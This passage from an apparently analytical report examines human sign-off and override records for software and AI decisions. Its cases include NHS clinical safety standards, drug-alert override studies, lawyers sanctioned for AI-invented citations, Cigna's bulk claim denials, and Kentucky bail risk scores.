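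Hospitals also buy a lot of software on their own, and the standards have much less effect on it. In early 2025 Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England. The 178 that could say how many products they used reported 14,747 deployments, counting a product once for each organisation that used it. Where organisations also gave data on assurance, 17.3% of deployments had safety cases under both standards, and 70.1% had no documented assurance. In the median organisation, about a quarter of deployments were fully assured.

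Some replies suggest why. One organisation wrote that it did not request DCB0129 documents when buying IT, because suppliers "should provide this by default". Others looked at old systems only after a serious incident, or thought the standards covered only a handful of core systems. Thirteen organisations reported full compliance, the largest with 50 products, so a hospital of moderate size can comply fully.

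A missing document does not prove that a product is unsafe. A council of safety officers has argued that old systems that have run for years without trouble probably carry less risk. Oskrochi and colleagues object that software faults can stay hidden for a long time. Their best example is a heart-disease risk calculator in a system for general practices, which gave wrong scores to more than 260,000 people between 2009 and 2016 before anyone noticed. Having a safety case doesn't prove much either, since some are lightly edited templates, and the researchers did not assess their quality. Two of the researchers sell clinical safety services and would gain from stricter enforcement. Still, the figures come from the hospitals' own answers, and the hospitals had little reason to make themselves look worse.

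Staffing probably explains part of the gap. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* (2026) summarises a follow-up analysis of the same requests, which found an average of 1.3 full-time-equivalent safety officers per trust. Many officers did the work on top of another job, and in 11 organisations it was part of a senior leader's role, such as chief nurse. The average trust in the first study had 107 deployments, or about 82 per full-time-equivalent officer. At roughly 220 working days a year, a full-time officer would have less than three days a year for each deployment, including new ones that need a full assessment. Officers typically receive 9 to 12 hours of training, much of it online.

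No national body routinely monitors compliance. Oskrochi and colleagues had to ask each organisation separately because they found no central mechanism for monitoring it. In most hospitals, therefore, nobody outside the organisation reads the safety case unless something goes wrong.

### The review of the standards and of medical AI

Although the standards are described as mandatory, health bodies currently only have to "have regard to" them, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Amendments that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions of the standards to require compliance, including from IT suppliers. Between January and July 2025, NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers. All the groups wanted the standards to remain mandatory, found them inadequate on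 AI, and called for clearer consequences for organisations that ignore them.

NHS England then held a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026, asking whether to keep the safety officer role, whether low-risk products should face fewer requirements, and whether people without a clinical registration should be able to do the job. The last change could relieve the shortage, and an experienced safety engineer may well understand an AI model better than a nurse with two days of training, but the engineer has no medical licence to lose. One option would let unregistered staff work under a registered clinician's supervision. This would keep a clinician's signature, but the clinician might sign work they have barely looked at.

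A second review, by the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, covered medical AI more broadly. It collected 761 responses between December 2025 and February 2026, and 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework was sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). The Commission's September report recommended, among other things, continuous monitoring of AI devices in real use, public access to safety information and tougher powers to protect patients, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation*. Robinson's *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026. If the MHRA publishes useful safety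 information, a hospital's officer will be able to check a product against more than the supplier's own documents.

### Reasons for dismissing a drug warning

The safety officer works mostly before a system goes live, while drug alerts produce a record of what happens afterwards. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the software compares the order with the patient's allergies, other medicines, age and kidney function, and shows a warning if it finds a conflict. The doctor can change the order or override the warning, and many systems prompt the doctor for a reason. The log then contains the warning, the decision, the doctor's name, the time and the reason, which is nearly everything a usable override record needs. It also includes the warnings that doctors accepted. Its main limitation is that it misses dangerous orders that don't trigger a warning.

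Much of the best evidence comes from Boston. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined three years of alerts in outpatient clinics and judged samples of the overrides against patients' charts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) looked only at warnings that two drugs may interact, and reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode the most. *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit* (Wong, Amato and colleagues, 2018) tracked what happened to patients after the override.

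| Study | Setting | Alerts | Override rate | Overrides judged appropriate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nanji and colleagues | Outpatient clinics | 157,483 | 53% | 53% |
| Slight and colleagues | Primary care, drug interactions only | 24,849 | 60% | 68% of those reviewed |
| Wong and colleagues | Intensive care | 2,448, all overridden | Not applicable | 82% |

The averages combine types of warning with very different results. In the outpatient study, doctors overrode 78% of kidney warnings and 77% of allergy warnings, but the reviewers judged only 12% of the kidney overrides appropriate, compared with 92% of the allergy overrides. Allergy warnings are often wrong because patients' records list mild side effects as allergies, or because the patient has since taken the drug without trouble. Kidney warnings are more often right, since many drugs build up to harmful levels when the kidneys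 work poorly. A hospital that set one target for its override rate would press doctors equally to reduce both kinds of override, although only the kidney overrides need to fall.

Inappropriate overrides appear to put patients at greater risk than appropriate ones. In intensive care, Wong and colleagues counted 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. The comparison is observational, and a reviewer who sees a dangerous combination is likely both to call the override inappropriate and to count a potential injury. Even so, the sixfold difference suggests that chart reviewers can tell which overrides are risky.

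### How accurate the stated reasons are

Doctors' stated reasons are much less reliable than the rest of the log. Slight and colleagues examined 121 overrides that they considered appropriate and in which the doctor had said she would monitor the patient as recommended. The charts showed that the doctor did so in only 43 (36%). In another 78 cases, the doctor stated that the patient had already taken the two drugs together, but the reviewers found no evidence of it.

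Requiring prescribers to enter a reason does not ensure that they give a useful one. *Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug-drug interaction alerts* (Grizzle, Mahmood and colleagues, 2007) examined 291,890 overrides at six US veterans' hospitals. The system required a reason for overriding the most serious warnings, but the researchers classed 53% of the entries as giving none and considered only 20% useful to the pharmacist checking the order.

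Probably few of these doctors were lying. Someone who has dismissed the same warning 50 times picks whichever reason makes it disappear fastest, and someone who means to order a blood test may simply forget. Hospitals could have the system order the relevant test automatically when a doctor chooses "will monitor". This would save the doctor a step and let the hospital check later whether the test was done. The same approach would help with the loan officer's reason codes in the first example, where choosing "second income missing from the model's data" could trigger a request for the missing payslip.

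### Alert fatigue and the removal of useless warnings

Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to warnings as their number grows. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians and found that the likelihood of a clinician accepting a reminder about a patient's care fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit. Unlike automation bias, alert fatigue leads people to ignore the machine, even when it is right. Both are partly responses to experience. A busy doctor who has found nine in ten warnings irrelevant will tend to dismiss the relevant one too.

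Hospitals use override records to decide which warnings to cut back. A committee of doctors and pharmacists typically ranks warnings by how often they appear and how often doctors override them, then reads a sample of charts for those that rank highest. It can switch a warning off, limit it to patients at real risk, or show it without interrupting the doctor. An expert panel convened for *Drug–drug interactions that should be non-interruptive in order to reduce alert fatigue in electronic health records* (Phansalkar, van der Sijs and colleagues, 2013) identified 33 interactions of low importance. Warnings about these made up 36% of all the interaction warnings that doctors saw at one institution.

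Sorting drug interaction warnings by severity seems to make doctors more likely to accept them. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same drug interaction database. One interrupted doctors in the same way for every warning, and the other varied the display by severity. Doctors accepted 29% of the moderately severe warnings at the hospital that varied the display and 10% at the other. With only two hospitals, other differences between them may explain some of the gap.

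Committees don't always agree on which warnings are useless, however. In *Turning off frequently overridden drug alerts* (2008), van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues showed 24 Dutch doctors and pharmacists the interaction warnings that their colleagues most often dismissed. The 24 did not unanimously favour switching off any of these warnings throughout the hospital. A surgeon may need a reminder that a heart specialist finds insulting, so switching warnings off by department may be more realistic.

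The opposite approach is to make overriding nearly impossible. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) reports a randomised trial with 1,981 clinicians. Some faced a near-total block when they tried to combine the blood thinner warfarin with a common antibiotic. These clinicians did what the researchers wanted after 57% of the alerts, compared with 14% in the control group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs. Letting clinicians override the alert would have been safer for these patients, even though most overrides of that warning were probably mistakes.

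### Logging how clinicians respond to AI

AI that reviews a whole consultation can trigger many more alerts than a list of drug interactions, so alert fatigue could easily return. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of such a system at 15 clinics of Penda Health, a company in Nairobi. A language model from OpenAI read the clinician's notes during the visit and gave a green, yellow or red rating. The clinician had to look at a red rating but could proceed regardless.

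The study covered 39,849 visits and randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without the tool. For those without it, the system still stored the model's ratings but did not show them. About 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red rating when clinicians could not see the ratings, compared with about 20% when they could. Independent doctors who rated a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups.

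The hidden ratings are the most useful part of this design because they give an estimate of what clinicians would have done without the tool. If the final red rate had been 40% in both groups, the clinicians would evidently have been clicking past the warnings.

The remaining 20% are harder to interpret because some clinicians were right to ignore the model, others missed a real problem, and some may have fixed it without updating the notes. A red rating that stays red is therefore not quite an override, and the clinic would need to review a sample of charts, as the Boston researchers did, to learn which were mistakes. OpenAI staff took part in the study, so a replication by a group without a stake in the product would be valuable.

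### What the two arrangements depend on

The clinical safety officer's role depends on a licensed profession. Medicine already had a register of clinicians, a disciplinary process and a habit of signing things personally, so hospitals did not have to create them. Licensed clinicians can be disciplined for what they sign, although the cases of doctors who approve insurance denials in bulk suggest that a licence doesn't guarantee careful work. An employer in another sector can copy the hazard log right away, but a professional body with the power to expel members takes years to build.

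The officer also needs a buyer who will refuse a product without a safety case. The national gates seem to be the strongest part of the English system, since a developer that fails them cannot connect its product to NHS services. Local purchasing is much weaker, and the compliance figures show that a national standard achieves little when it is left out of the contract. A clause making payment conditional on a DCB0129 safety case would cost a hospital very little, but the hospital would still need an officer with time to read the safety cases it receives.

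Override logs require fewer institutions but more continuing work. No regulator has to approve them, and hospitals use them mainly to fix the software, so doctors have less reason to fear them than disciplinary files. Aviation's incident reporting gives pilots formal protection for similar reasons. However, someone has to read the charts. At ten minutes per case, a pharmacist could review 100 overrides in about 17 hours, which a hospital can manage a few times a year for its most frequent warnings.

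## Professional sign-off by lawyers and by doctors reviewing insurance claims

A clinical safety officer signs once for a whole system before anyone uses it, whereas lawyers and insurance companies' doctors sign individual pieces of work, such as a court filing or the refusal of a claim. Software may have produced most of what they sign. Both can lose their licences. Judges around the world have caught lawyers citing cases that an AI system invented, but when doctors at a large US insurer signed denials at a rate of almost one per second, hardly anyone outside the company knew. This difference in detection is mostly due to who else reads the work.

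### What a lawyer's signature covers

The leading English authority is *Ayinde v Haringey*, decided by two High Court judges in June 2025. They held that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research. The court compared this duty to the responsibility lawyers already had for mistakes when they relied on a trainee's work or an internet search.

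The rule avoids most of the arguments about blame that followed the bank's loan refusals in the first example, because a lawyer who files an invented case can't blame the company that built the chatbot. It is also easy to check that a case exists. The National Archives publishes English judgments online for free, and searching for a case name takes a minute or two.

Courts can respond to a breach in several ways, and the more severe responses generally require proof of a worse state of mind:

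| Response | When it applies in England |
| --- | --- |
| Public criticism | Rarely enough on its own when someone has cited fake cases |
| Wasted costs order | The lawyer acted improperly, unreasonably or negligently, and this cost another party money |
| Striking out | The filing abuses the court's process; one judge struck out an appeal that cited 25 non-existent cases |
| Referral to the regulator | Likely to be appropriate whenever a lawyer files false citations |
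| Contempt of court | The lawyer knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true; up to two years in prison |
| Referral to the police | The lawyer deliberately tried to pervert the course of justice; the maximum sentence is life |

After a referral, the professional body investigates, and a tribunal can fine, suspend or expel the lawyer. Unlike a costs order, which concerns a single case, a suspension stops the lawyer from taking any cases.

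### Five invented cases in a housing claim

Frederick Ayinde sued the London borough of Haringey because it had not housed him while it reviewed a decision about his homelessness. A charitable law centre ran the case and hired a barrister still in training (a pupil) to write the legal argument. She cited five cases that did not exist, one of which had the reference number of a real judgment about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the law required the council to house him during the review, when it only allowed this.

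The council's solicitor could not find the five cases and asked for them in February 2025. The law centre asked the barrister for copies several times but never got them. In March it sent the council a reply that the barrister had drafted, which described the citations as "cosmetic errors". The council applied for its wasted costs, and in April a judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each and referred both to their regulators.

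The case then went to the two High Court judges. The barrister denied using AI tools but said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising it. She could not produce the list of cases she said she had worked from, because a senior colleague had advised her to delete it. The judges saw two possibilities, either of which would be contempt: she had cited fake cases deliberately, or she had used AI and her denial was untrue. They decided against contempt proceedings, partly because she was very junior and partly because such proceedings could not be used to examine the people who had trained and supervised her. They referred her to the regulator again, along with the solicitor who ran the law centre.

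Nobody established whether AI wrote the citations, but the costs order did not depend on it. The judge who made the order did not need to know where the false cases came from to find that the lawyer had put them before the court. Personal sign-off therefore has the advantage of working even where there is no record of what the machine produced. But a record would have mattered for contempt, which depends on what the lawyer knew.

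Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone fits the barrister's position poorly because, although she was inexperienced and apparently overstretched, she could have searched for five case names. The judges gave little weight to the possibility that her chambers lacked textbooks or paid databases.

The court heard a second case alongside Ayinde's, in which a businessman was claiming £89.4 million from a Qatari bank. His solicitor had relied on legal research that the businessman did himself with AI tools. The filings contained 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that did not exist. One invented decision was attributed to the judge handling the claim, and she referred the matter onward. The High Court judges accepted that the solicitor had not known the citations were false, but still referred him to the regulator.

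### An Ontario lawyer loses her licence for six months

In spring 2025, Justice Frederick Myers of the Ontario Superior Court could not find several cases cited in a family-law filing. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Canadian lawyer ‘misled court on AI use’* (2026), three of the four cases the filing cited did not exist and the fourth contradicted the lawyer's argument.

*‘Out of character’* (Mach, 2026) describes what followed. The judge asked the lawyer whether she had used ChatGPT, and she said no. He ordered her to explain why he should not cite her for contempt. She then wrote that her staff had used it without her knowledge, promised to take at least six hours of training, and apologised, and he accepted this. The Law Society of Ontario, her professional body, had meanwhile begun an investigation. When its investigator asked which employee was responsible, she first refused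 to cooperate and later admitted that she had written the filing herself; she had not employed an associate since 2020.

In July 2026 the Law Society Tribunal suspended her for six months and ordered her to pay the law society C$10,000. She may be the first Canadian lawyer to lose a licence, even temporarily, partly because of invented citations. The tribunal considered her lies worse than her failure to check. It also took account of her clean 30-year record and her free work for a client whose legal aid had run out. The judge had referred the contempt matter to Ontario's attorney general, and it was still open when the tribunal ruled.

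The court had accepted a false explanation, and the professional body discovered the truth by asking one more question. Investigators with the power to demand answers can therefore uncover new facts even after a judge has dealt with a case.

Dishonesty isn't necessary for a heavy penalty, though. In August 2026, in its first case about AI errors, England's Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal struck off Abhishek Kumar, a registered foreign lawyer. Legal Futures' *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT* reports that he had used AI to write his defence to a separate charge, which followed his conviction for employing someone who had no right to work. The regulator's counsel spotted the errors, and Kumar used AI again to write his reply, which contained more false material. The barrister Matthew Lee notes in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026) that nobody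 alleged dishonesty. The tribunal said it would have imposed the same sanction for the AI errors alone.

Some courts bar lawyers or remove them from cases. The European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer for two years over fabricated citations and other errors, according to Scottish Legal News' *ECtHR bars Romanian lawyer for two years over AI-generated citations*. A US federal judge removed a California attorney from a Massachusetts insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

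### Whether sanctions have reduced invented citations

The best-known count of court cases involving AI-invented material is *AI Hallucination Cases*, kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. It lists court decisions, not filings, and normally includes one only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on such material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the list had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Lee's separate UK tracker, which includes suspected cases, had 76 in September.

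Charlotin's quarterly numbers have fallen during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. The evidence that the sanctions caused this decline is weak.

The timing doesn't fit well with the idea that sanctions reduce these cases. A New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in the first famous case, *Mata v. Avianca*, in 2023, and the High Court issued its warning in June 2025. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) found that Charlotin's database grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 by mid-December. But he only started collecting cases in April 2025, and part of the growth came from adding older ones, so it doesn't show that the sanctions failed.

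The recent fall may also be smaller than it looks. The four 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. That is 254 more than the database held in mid-December 2025. A few of those 254 will be decisions from the last two weeks of the year, but most were probably older ones that Charlotin found later. The counts for the latest quarters are likely to grow in the same way.

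Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. They have no licence to lose, although a court can still make them pay costs. If professional discipline were causing the decline, cases involving lawyers should be falling faster than those involving everyone else. A quarterly breakdown by type of filer would test this. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, which would reduce errors in both groups.

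Nobody knows what share of all filings the database captures. In *A Typology of Typos*, Sobel, Liu and Park searched millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025 and found no spike in invalid citations. One explanation they offer is that humans are also bad at citing cases, so invented citations may be hard to distinguish from ordinary mistakes. Charlotin has also concluded that, all things considered, there are not that many cases of invented citations.

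Better software is more likely than sanctions to have caused the fall in fake cases, though sanctions have probably made many lawyers more careful, including colleagues of those publicly suspended. As fake cases become rarer, the remaining errors may be harder to catch. An opponent can discover that a case doesn't exist by searching for its name, but has to read a real case to learn that it doesn't support the argument.

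### Garfield AI and its named solicitors

England also has law firms whose service comes entirely from software. In spring 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors and their firms, authorised the first, Garfield.Law. It guides businesses through the small claims court to recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*.

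The ordinary rules still apply to the firm. The SRA said that named regulated solicitors are responsible for all of the system's outputs and for anything that goes wrong. The firm must also carry insurance, so a client with a valid claim doesn't depend on one solicitor's savings. The system cannot propose case law, which prevents the error the barrister made in Ayinde's case. It takes a step only when the client approves. The SRA also required closer oversight of claims during the launch.

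People chasing a £3,000 debt usually hire a law firm because they don't know the procedure, so their approval is a weak check on legal quality and the lawyer's check matters more. Philip Young, co-founder of the law firm Garfield, says in *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026) that a lawyer reviews documents a language model has helped write before the firm issues them. He adds that lawyers now rarely change anything, and that the human in the loop may soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit".

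He may be right, but a low rate of changes can't prove it, because the lawyers may have stopped reading closely. Garfield could test them with planted errors, as in X-ray screening, or have an outside solicitor review a random sample. If the lawyers made good documents worse more often than they fixed bad ones, the firm would have a case for dropping the check. The named solicitors would still be accountable, but they would answer for the system's overall performance, much as the head of lending does.

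The SRA authorised a second such firm, LawFairy, in February 2026. It handles immigration questions and flags the ones that need human judgement. Sönke Lund, who chairs an International Bar Association working group on AI, told Thomas that existing complaints systems may not be ready for disputes in which no individual lawyer exercised judgement.

### Cigna's doctors and 1.2 seconds a case

US health insurers refuse to pay for treatments they consider medically unnecessary, and many states require a doctor to make that decision. In March 2023 the journalists Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong described how the insurer Cigna made these decisions in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, a joint investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum.

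Cigna's system, called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), compared the procedure on each bill with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for that procedure. Cigna paid the claim if they matched. Otherwise, the claim went into a batch for one of Cigna's doctors, who could sign the denials without opening any patient's file. According to internal records, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours altogether. One doctor denied about 121,000 of these claims.

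Cigna objected to this account. It said PxDx was a simple sorting tool that used no AI and helped the company pay doctors faster for common, low-cost procedures. It also said the review happened after treatment, so the system never denied anyone care, and that patients and doctors could resubmit a claim or appeal.

Parts of this reply are reasonable. Matching two codes doesn't take AI, and a bill with the wrong code may need a correction more than a doctor's review. But in that case the doctor's signature adds nothing, and Cigna should have told patients that a code didn't match. Instead, they received letters saying that a treatment was not medically necessary, which implies that somebody had considered their medical situation. Patients who have already had the test don't lose care when a claim is denied, but they are billed for it.

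In July 2023, patients sued Cigna in federal court in California (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). They argued that their insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director, but that software had made the decision. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some claims and let others continue, finding that Cigna's reading of the plans conflicted with their wording. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not decide how Cigna's doctors had worked.

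### Laws that reserve denials to a clinician

California responded with Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025. Insurers may still use AI or other software to review claims, but the software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision, and must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law covers "other software tools" as well as AI, so Cigna's argument that PxDx was only a sorting tool would not exempt it.

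The useful part of the law is the duty to consider the patient's history, which a doctor can hardly do without opening the file. Requiring only a doctor's signature would have changed nothing at Cigna, where doctors already signed every denial. But the law sets no minimum review time and doesn't require insurers to log how long each review took. California's regulators can inspect the software and audit how an insurer uses it, but they would probably need to request timing data to find another case like Cigna's.

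At least four other states had passed similar laws by the end of 2025:

- Texas bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part.
- Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial personally and to use independent judgement, without relying solely on someone else's recommendation. Its law took effect in July 2026.
- Maryland does not let AI deny, delay or change care.
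- Nebraska does not let an insurer use AI as the sole basis for a denial on medical grounds.

A doctor who approves 50 software recommendations with one click might satisfy a ban on AI as the "sole basis" for a denial, because a human technically took part. Arizona's wording is harder to satisfy with bulk approvals.

All of these laws leave out many patients. Most Americans with insurance through work are in plans where the employer pays claims directly, and federal law largely exempts those plans from state insurance rules. States also can't regulate how Medicare, the federal programme for older people, reviews claims.

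### Medicare's WISeR programme

In January 2026, Medicare began testing the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in six states: Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Traditional Medicare had rarely required approval in advance. Under WISeR, technology companies use AI to help review requests for a short list of treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes, nerve stimulators and some knee surgery. Providers can skip the request, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays. Medicare scheduled the model to run until the end of 2031.

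Only a licensed clinician can refuse a request. But the clinician works for a company that Medicare pays a share of the money saved by avoiding unnecessary care, so the company earns more when its reviewers refuse more requests. Medicare adjusts the payment for quality and can audit decisions, and providers may resubmit a refused request as often as they like. These protections are sensible, but the payment formula works against them. A flat fee per review, with a penalty for each refusal that an independent reviewer overturns, would give the companies a better reason to be accurate.

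One advantage of WISeR over PxDx is that many reviews happen before treatment, when the hospital or surgeon still stands to lose the payment and knows the patient's case well. The provider can contest a bad refusal more easily than a patient with a $300 bill. How often providers resubmit and how often they win will be worth watching.

### Who checks the signature

In almost every court case above, someone outside the lawyer's office found the error. Haringey's solicitor found it in Ayinde's case, the judge found it in the Ontario case, and the regulator's counsel found it in Kumar's. An opposing lawyer gains from finding a fake case because the discovery damages the other side and may lead to a costs order. The check takes minutes, and the lawyer doing it is already paid to read the filing.

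A patient who receives a denial letter has much less information for challenging the decision. She can't see what was on the reviewer's screen or how long he looked at it, and she may not know enough medicine to judge his conclusion. Appealing takes hours of paperwork, often for a claim of a few hundred dollars. Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal one kind of PxDx denial, according to the 2023 investigation.

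Actual appeal rates can be even lower. The health research organisation KFF found in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* (2025) that people appealed fewer than 1% of denied in-network claims on the federal marketplace. In private Medicare plans, KFF found that patients and doctors appealed about 12% of refused requests for advance approval in 2023, and that insurers reversed about 82% of the appealed refusals. People presumably appeal the cases they expect to win, so the other refusals were probably wrong less often. But even if only one in five of those was wrong, about 18 in every 100 refusals would be wrong and never appealed, compared with about 10 that insurers reversed.

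Outside checking can fail in court as well. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* describes an extradition case in which the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes most crimes in England and Wales, cited two authorities that did not exist. Its junior barrister copied them into a second document, and they were not caught at the stage where a judge decides whether an appeal may proceed. The barrister later questioned them internally, shortly before the other side noticed. Lee commented that readers may assume someone has already checked a citation that appears more than once.

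Checking is weaker still when nobody opposes the claim. Garfield handles small debt claims, many of which go undefended. The SRA's ban on proposing case law therefore matters more here than it would in a commercial dispute with lawyers on both sides.

A sector that wants to rely on professional sign-off therefore needs an outsider who sees the work, can test it easily and has a reason to do so. If no such person exists, a regulator has to appoint one. It could send a random 1% of insurance denials to independent doctors, whether or not the patient appealed, and publish each insurer's error rate. The insurers should pay for this, since they chose to automate the first review.

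### When the employer sets the pace

A medical board can discipline a doctor, but it doesn't license the insurer that employs her. Insurers have argued that a board can't discipline a doctor for refusing a claim, because such decisions are about payment and not medicine. An Arizona appeals court rejected that argument in 1997, in *Murphy v. Board of Medical Examiners*. It held that an insurer's medical director had made a medical decision when he refused to approve gallbladder surgery, so the state board had authority over him.

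The boards' authority doesn't help much here, because they mostly act when someone reports a doctor, and the patients whom Cigna refused had no way of knowing about the 1.2-second reviews. Disciplining one reviewer would also achieve little if the insurer gave her batch to someone else. She fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone better than the barrister did, since she can't read 60,000 files a month however careful she is. She can refuse to sign, and probably should, but she may lose her job.

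A state medical board could make it easier for a doctor to refuse to sign unreviewed denials by adopting a rule that no doctor may call a treatment medically unnecessary without opening the patient's record. She could show the rule to her manager, and the insurer could not simply replace her with someone more willing, because the rule would apply to every doctor it could hire in that state. Insurers could still press doctors to open each file for only a few seconds, so the board would need access to logs showing how long each file was open.

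The board could also pursue the doctor who sets the quota. Chief medical officers usually hold licences too, and they know how many denials each reviewer signs. In *Ayinde*, the High Court took a step towards holding supervisors accountable. It said that heads of chambers and managing partners must take practical steps to ensure their lawyers comply with their duties, and that it would ask about those steps in future hearings. It also asked the barrister's regulator to examine how her chambers had supervised her and allocated her work.

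English legal regulation has a further advantage. The SRA authorises firms as well as individual solicitors, so it can put conditions on how a firm like Garfield operates before the firm takes its first client. In US health insurance, the medical board oversees the doctor and a separate insurance regulator oversees the company, so the insurance regulator would have to limit the number of denials per doctor. Insurers would resist, because spending even five minutes on each file would have taken Cigna's doctors 25,000 hours instead of 100.

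## What override records show about judges and child-protection screeners

A regulator could learn whether insurers' own reviewers improve on the software's decisions by having independent doctors re-examine a sample of insurance denials. Economists have studied the same question for judges in two US jurisdictions, and computer scientists have studied it for the staff who screen calls to a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania. In each place, researchers could see what an algorithm recommended, what the official decided and, in many cases, what happened next.

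The judges' decisions are about bail. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and often makes release depend on a payment. Many courts give the judge a pretrial risk score, which the judge is usually free to ignore. The score estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or face a new arrest if released.

### Kentucky judges and a recommendation they could override by phone

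From March 2011 to June 2013, Kentucky used one fixed checklist to score defendants. A court employee interviewed the defendant in jail and added up points for facts such as a pending case or an earlier failure to appear. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The employee then described the case by phone to a judge, who decided within a few minutes.

In June 2011 a state law made discussion of the risk level, previously optional, a compulsory part of these calls. The law also recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, about 90% of cases. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but a few words to the court employee, such as "flight risk", were enough, according to Albright (2025) in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*.

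The law professor Megan Stevenson was the first to study the change. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), she compared trends in bail decisions before and after the law took effect. The share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, according to The Intercept (2020). More than half of that gain had disappeared by the start of 2016.

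Even at first, the law got few extra people out of jail. The release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67%, but the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2018) calculates that it would have risen to 100% if judges had followed every recommendation. Most of the people who no longer had to pay bail would presumably have paid it and been released anyway. The median judge granted release without money bail to only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, overriding the recommendation for the other 63%.

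An override rate of 63% would alarm a bank, but it doesn't prove that Kentucky's judges thought the scores were wrong. The legislature set a much more lenient cutoff than judges were used to. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching their earlier practice would have applied to scores below 4, but the law applied it to scores below 14. A judge could agree that a defendant with 10 points posed a moderate risk and still want money bail for moderate risks. If a log stores only the recommendation and the decision, reviewers can't distinguish her from a judge who distrusts the checklist. The court could separate the two by asking judges to record their own estimate of the risk.

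### A recommendation as protection from blame

Albright tested whether a recommendation affects judges even when it gives them no new information. Kentucky suited this question because it introduced recommendations in June 2011 without changing the checklist. Using about 131,000 cases, she compared the change in bail decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants, who gained a recommendation, with the change for high-risk defendants, who did not. She also compared cases just below and just above the 14-point line, since a defendant with 13 points is much like one with 14.

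Decisions not to set money bail became about 50% more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Part of this increase could have come from judges who had never asked for the risk level before it became compulsory. Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation does not, and estimated that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the other 20%, she found that the recommendation alone made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common for defendants near the 14-point line.

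Her explanation is that the recommendation protects judges from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a serious crime, the mistake is visible, whereas nobody can show that a jailed defendant would have behaved well. A judge who followed a legal recommendation to release can point to the legislature. The results fit this account, but they would also fit judges who took the recommendation as a sign of what the state expected. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed judges in four large US criminal courts and found that they used the scores strategically. This suggests that some agreements in a log have more to do with the judge's position than with the defendant.

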